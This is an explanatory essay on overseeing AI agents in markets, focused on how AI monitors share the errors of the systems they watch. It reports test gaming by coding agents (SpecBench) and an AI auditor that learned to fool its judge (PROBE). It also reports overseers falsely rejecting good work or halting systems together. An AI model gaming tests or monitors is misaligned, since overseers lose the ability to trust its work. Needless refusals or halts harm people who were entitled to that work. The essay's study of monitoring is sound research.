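An exchange can stop trading because it controls the place where trading happens. Every order arrives through a member firm that the exchange can identify and discipline. Every share has a price, and a large departure from its recent history is a sensible warning. Even with excellent data, though, a market's monitoring can track the wrong measure, as happened one morning in August 2015. Agents that shop, negotiate and pay across the internet have no common venue and often no common measure of their activity. An index of that activity would have to combine prices, payments and messages, and nobody yet knows what a normal day looks like.

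Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, argues that agents' effect on a market depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how institutions spread, connect and govern them. Gong's framework includes how varied the agents are, how much infrastructure they share and how visible their behaviour is to supervisors. On an exchange, that behaviour is highly visible almost by design. The framework is theoretical, and its small empirical test covers only one part. Gong expects that agents will mostly work under supervision within human decision processes in the near term, which would leave time to build some of what is missing.

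Much of what makes market-wide halts work is organisational. The US data processors rehearse these halts four times a year, and exchanges must take part in at least two of the tests. While preparing for a 2019 rehearsal of the full-day closure that follows a 20 percent fall, the exchanges found that they had different plans for opening the next morning and that a shared system would have rejected closing prices sent during the halt. They had never needed the 20 percent rule, so without the rehearsal they would have discovered these problems in a real emergency. They agreed on one procedure and fixed the system by the spring of 2020.

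Payment networks and large online marketplaces could run similar rehearsals, because they know their participants and can require them to attend. For agents that deal with one another directly, someone would first have to decide who should take part.

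## Whether overseers make the same mistakes as the systems they watch

A market circuit breaker only compares a number with a threshold, so it cannot misread the news the way a trader might. Agents that don't share a market price would need overseers that can read and judge their messages, and these overseers would probably be AI models much like the agents. Such an overseer would improve safety only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the agents it watches.

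Suppose agents take 10,000 actions, of which 1,000 are faulty, and two checks, A and B, each miss 10 percent of faults. A lets 100 faults through. If B's errors are unrelated to A's, B misses 10 percent of those 100, leaving 10, or 1 percent of all the faults. If B misses 60 percent of what A missed, 60 remain, or 6 percent. In general the share of faults that get past both checks is

*m* × *q*,

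where *m* is the share that A misses and *q* the share of those that B misses too. Testing each check separately gives the same 10 percent in both cases, so a supervisor has to test them on the same faults to learn *q*.

### How alike AI models' errors are

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are usually right, so raw agreement reveals little about their mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with

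*κ* = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*),

where *A* is how often two models agree and *E* is how often unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. Suppose two models each get 80 percent of four-option questions right. Unrelated models would both be right on 64 percent and would choose the same wrong option on about 1 percent, so *E* is about 0.65. If the two models actually agree on 80 percent, *κ* is about 0.42. Unrelated models score 0 and models that always agree score 1. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also picks up differences in confidence.

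Goel and colleagues then had nine AI models mark other models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. These judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between mark and similarity. This is partly because capable models tend to resemble capable judges, but the link remained for every judge after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, with 51 percent to the Qwen model's 41.

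According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a judge that relies on its own knowledge accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, and rejects a right answer if it would have got the question wrong. In the paper's data, judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models and understated that of stronger ones, which complicates any plan to have a small, cheap model watch a more capable one.

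They also found that, on 14,042 questions with three wrong options each, pairs drawn from 71 models chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time when both were wrong. Random choice among the wrong options would produce a match a third of the time. The 60 percent is not the *q* in the formula above, because it leaves out questions that only one model got wrong. If an overseer would itself fail half of the questions an agent gets wrong, and choose the agent's answer on 60 percent of those, it would approve about 30 percent of the agent's errors.

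Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often on these questions. Accuracy mattered more, as two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. Goel and colleagues found the same trend when they compared 130 models from different developers, and Ross and colleagues saw it among trading agents. Exam questions are very different from bank transfers, and these models date from 2025 or earlier, but tests of newer models as judges have produced similar results.

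### What more overseers add

A firm can guard against one overseer's errors by having several vote, but this helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten AI judges on 1,133 pairs of responses where the better one was already known. The judges were five open-weight models, which anyone can download, each given two styles of instruction. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21. Using the formula for how far the errors of similar trading agents cancel out, the ten judges' combined evidence was only about as precise as that of 3.5 independent judges.

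The table gives their results for several panels on a smaller set of 400 pairs.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

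The three judges from different leading companies erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. At an error rate of 8 percent, this implies that one judge would repeat about 60 percent of another's errors, as in the unfavourable case above. Each judge made only about 30 errors on this test, so the figure is rough.

Building the judge differently may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. The paper examined how three language models had judged the cases behind the 84 most confident errors that one decision model, Jev, made on graded scales. The language models gave the same wrong answer 96 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected if the errors were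 unrelated. A decision model from another company gave the same wrong answer 86.5 percent of the time. Some of these errors may be disputes about the right answer, since most of Jev's errors came from cases on which the human raters had disagreed.

Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated a cascade, in which the cheap decision model handles cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a language model. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, the best cascade built on the standard language models beat the best single judge by only 2.7 points. Its main advantage was lower cost, since the language models cost at least 16 times as much.

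A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but the vote did not always select the correct answer.

Voting cannot correct an error that every model makes. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 5.2 percent of the problems, more than twice the share predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Because that share is only 17 problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports four such failures in 198 science questions, each caused by a convention or rule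 of thumb that the whole panel shared.

Not all models make the same mistakes. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors across 62 tasks, compared with an average of 0.90 for several other models. Pairs of overseers with different errors can therefore exist, but a buyer has to test models to find them.

These studies all concern judgments of single answers or documents, and none puts an overseer in charge of a market. A market overseer might also read the same sources as the agents. If it had read the misleading comments that Ross and colleagues showed their trading agents, it might have accepted them too and seen nothing wrong with the selling.

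### When overseers reject correct work

Overseers can also fail by objecting to good work. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a detailed record of an agent's work makes overseers gullible. In each of 19 tasks, an assistant recommended a restaurant to a user with several requirements, such as a low price and good service. The recommendation either met them all or broke exactly one, and the overseer could always see a customer review that exposed any problem. Only the record of the assistant's work varied, from no record to a long list of steps claiming that the result had been double-checked. Five AI models made 4,551 usable judgments.

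The overseers caught more than 99 percent of the bad recommendations whatever the record looked like. But they rejected 39 percent of the good ones with no record and 60 percent with the most elaborate record. For the worst overseer, a Qwen model, this rejection rate rose from 58 to 96 percent. It rose much less for two Claude Opus models, from 22 to 30 percent and from 26 to 37 percent.

The elaborate records lowered the amount of doubt the overseers needed before objecting, but did not make them worse at telling good work from bad. Part of the trouble was that the reviews were displayed without the names of the restaurants they described. Adding the names cut the Qwen model's false alarm rate on the longest record from 96 to 65 percent, though the rate still rose as the records became more detailed. The model was about 94 percent confident when it was wrong, almost exactly as confident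 as when it correctly approved something, so a firm could not have used its confidence to filter out its mistakes.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues calculate the effects of this suspicion. In a batch of 1,000 recommendations, half of them bad, detailed records would prevent 7 missed errors but add 105 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. Real faults are usually much rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 were bad and the rates stayed the same, the records would prevent about one missed error every seven batches and add 208 false alarms to each batch. A missed error would then have to do nearly 1,500 times as much harm as a false alarm.

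As with market surveillance software, false alarms do far more damage if the overseer can halt other systems. Suppose two overseers each miss 10 percent of faults and wrongly object to 10 percent of acceptable actions, and their errors are unrelated. If either can halt an action alone, only 1 percent of faults get through, but the overseers stop 19 percent of acceptable actions. If both must object, they stop only 1 percent of acceptable actions, but 19 percent of faults get through. Adding a second overseer therefore reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

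Shared errors make false halts more dangerous because the halts can coincide. If the overseers at ten banks each wrongly freeze withdrawals on one day in a thousand, and their errors are unrelated, all ten banks will practically never freeze together. If the overseers all run the same model on the same news, the banks could all freeze together about once every three years. Customers unable to withdraw money from any of them would have good reason to panic, and the overseers would have caused the kind of collective harm they were meant to prevent.

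*Beyond Accuracy* covers 19 tasks in one narrow domain, and the evidence of every fault was visible. When a fault is hidden, records might make overseers more likely to accept the faulty work. The findings are still a good reason to test an overseer on work known to be sound, as well as on faulty work, before giving it the power to stop other systems.

### Different developers and designs

The cheapest way to reduce shared mistakes is to buy the overseer and the agent from different companies. The evidence that this works is weak, because having the same developer explains little of the similarity in models' errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim had more success mixing leading models with smaller open-weight ones, whose errors had a correlation of only about 0.07 with those of the leading models. Their panel of eleven models was equivalent to more independent judges than any other panel in the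 table, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate than the majority vote of the three best models, because the small models were wrong so often.

Varying the programming language and tools does not remove shared mistakes either. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, collected 48 programs that AI agents wrote to the same specification for a missile-launch decision. The agents used models from several companies and three programming languages. On a million test inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were unrelated. Many of the programs used the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found the same pattern of joint failure in 1986 in programs by 27 human programmers.

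Voting still helped. The average program failed 387 times in the million tests, while the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed 131 times. But one terrible program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and any two sound programs could outvote it. Some groups still failed 419 times because their programs had the shared mistake. A panel of overseers therefore protects well against one bad overseer but poorly against a misunderstanding that its members share.

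A buyer might do better to choose overseers by measuring how much they differ from the systems they will watch. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used file-compression software to compare texts from 38 models. If one model's text helps to compress another's, the two share patterns. The fifth of model pairs that differed most on this measure had about half as much shared failure beyond chance as the fifth that differed least. Differences in the meaning of the texts predicted almost none of the shared failure. The link between compression difference and shared failure is modest, though it held on all ten benchmarks, and no one has yet used it to pick overseers.

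### Checks that do not learn

Where fixed checks apply, they have the best record of avoiding the same mistakes as the systems they watch. For example, a program that counts the cash leaving a bank does not assess whether the withdrawals are sensible, so it cannot make the same misjudgement as the agents that ordered them. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (2026) compares Vouch, a checker without an AI model, with AI judges in deciding which answers from AI-written simulations to trust. When both released the same number of answers, 1.1 to 3.5 percent of those released by the AI judges were wrong, compared with 0 to 0.2 percent for Vouch.

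Fixed checks can also expose an AI judge's false alarms. In *PROBE* (2026), an AI judge found violations of company policy in 77 percent of 207 cases, while people found them in 20 percent. *PROBE* also used the judge to train an AI auditor that provokes agents into breaking rules. During training, the number of times the judge flagged agents for changing data without the user's confirmation rose from 133 to 302. A simple program that looked for the missing confirmation confirmed none of these violations. The auditor had learned to produce conversations that the judge mistook for violations.

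Such checks work only for what someone can define exactly. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) describes a way around this limit. A language model writes many small checking programs, and a search keeps the set that best matches known correct results. The selection greatly improved the checks, which suggests that the first drafts were often poor. The programs behave predictably, but a misunderstanding in the model that wrote them could survive as a permanent rule, like the wrong circle in the missile programs.

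### Hidden tests

An agent that knows the test can learn to pass it without doing the job. *SpecBench* (2026) measures this in coding agents by comparing their results on visible and hidden tests. Strong and weak models both passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden tests, but every model still did worse on them than on the visible ones. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that failing a hidden test does not prove cheating, because an honest attempt can also contain a bug.

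The same method could measure an overseer. If a supervisor secretly planted 200 faults among agents' real actions, about 2 should get past both checks in the opening example if the checks' errors were unrelated, and about 12 if B repeated 60 percent of A's misses. The difference would be large enough to tell the two cases apart without knowing why the checks agree. Planted faults can represent only dangers that somebody has thought of, and a bank run would have to be simulated.

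### Human audits of samples

People can check a random sample of an overseer's decisions, which has the advantage of requiring no assumptions about the overseer. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) had people label a random 5 to 15 percent of cases and used the AI judges' verdicts only to make the estimates more precise. The estimates stayed as reliable as promised even when the researchers made every judge fail on the same 8 percent of cases.

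An audit has to be repeated when the agents change. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows mathematically that a judge's error rate can depend on the records it reads, so a rate measured on one agent may not hold for another.

In the opening example, people who audited a random 5 percent of the approved actions would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 60 faults that slipped past similar checks, or a 40 percent chance if only 10 had slipped past. But they would find just three of the 60 on average, so the audit would reveal that the overseers were missing faults but leave most of those faults undetected.

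Human auditors are useful partly because different people tend to make different errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three AI models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. Adding a second person to a first therefore helps more than adding a second model to a first, although these figures do not prove that people catch what the models miss.

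The people checking the overseers must also be right. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that checking a judge against mistaken human labels measures its agreement with people rather than its accuracy. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues expect it to become harder for people to judge correctly. Training on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they overlook, and some AI errors may be so unlike human ones that reviewers do not think to look for them. In Christiano's story, people can no longer tell which of their auditors are right. Random audits can warn of shared error only while people can still recognise a mistake when they are shown one.
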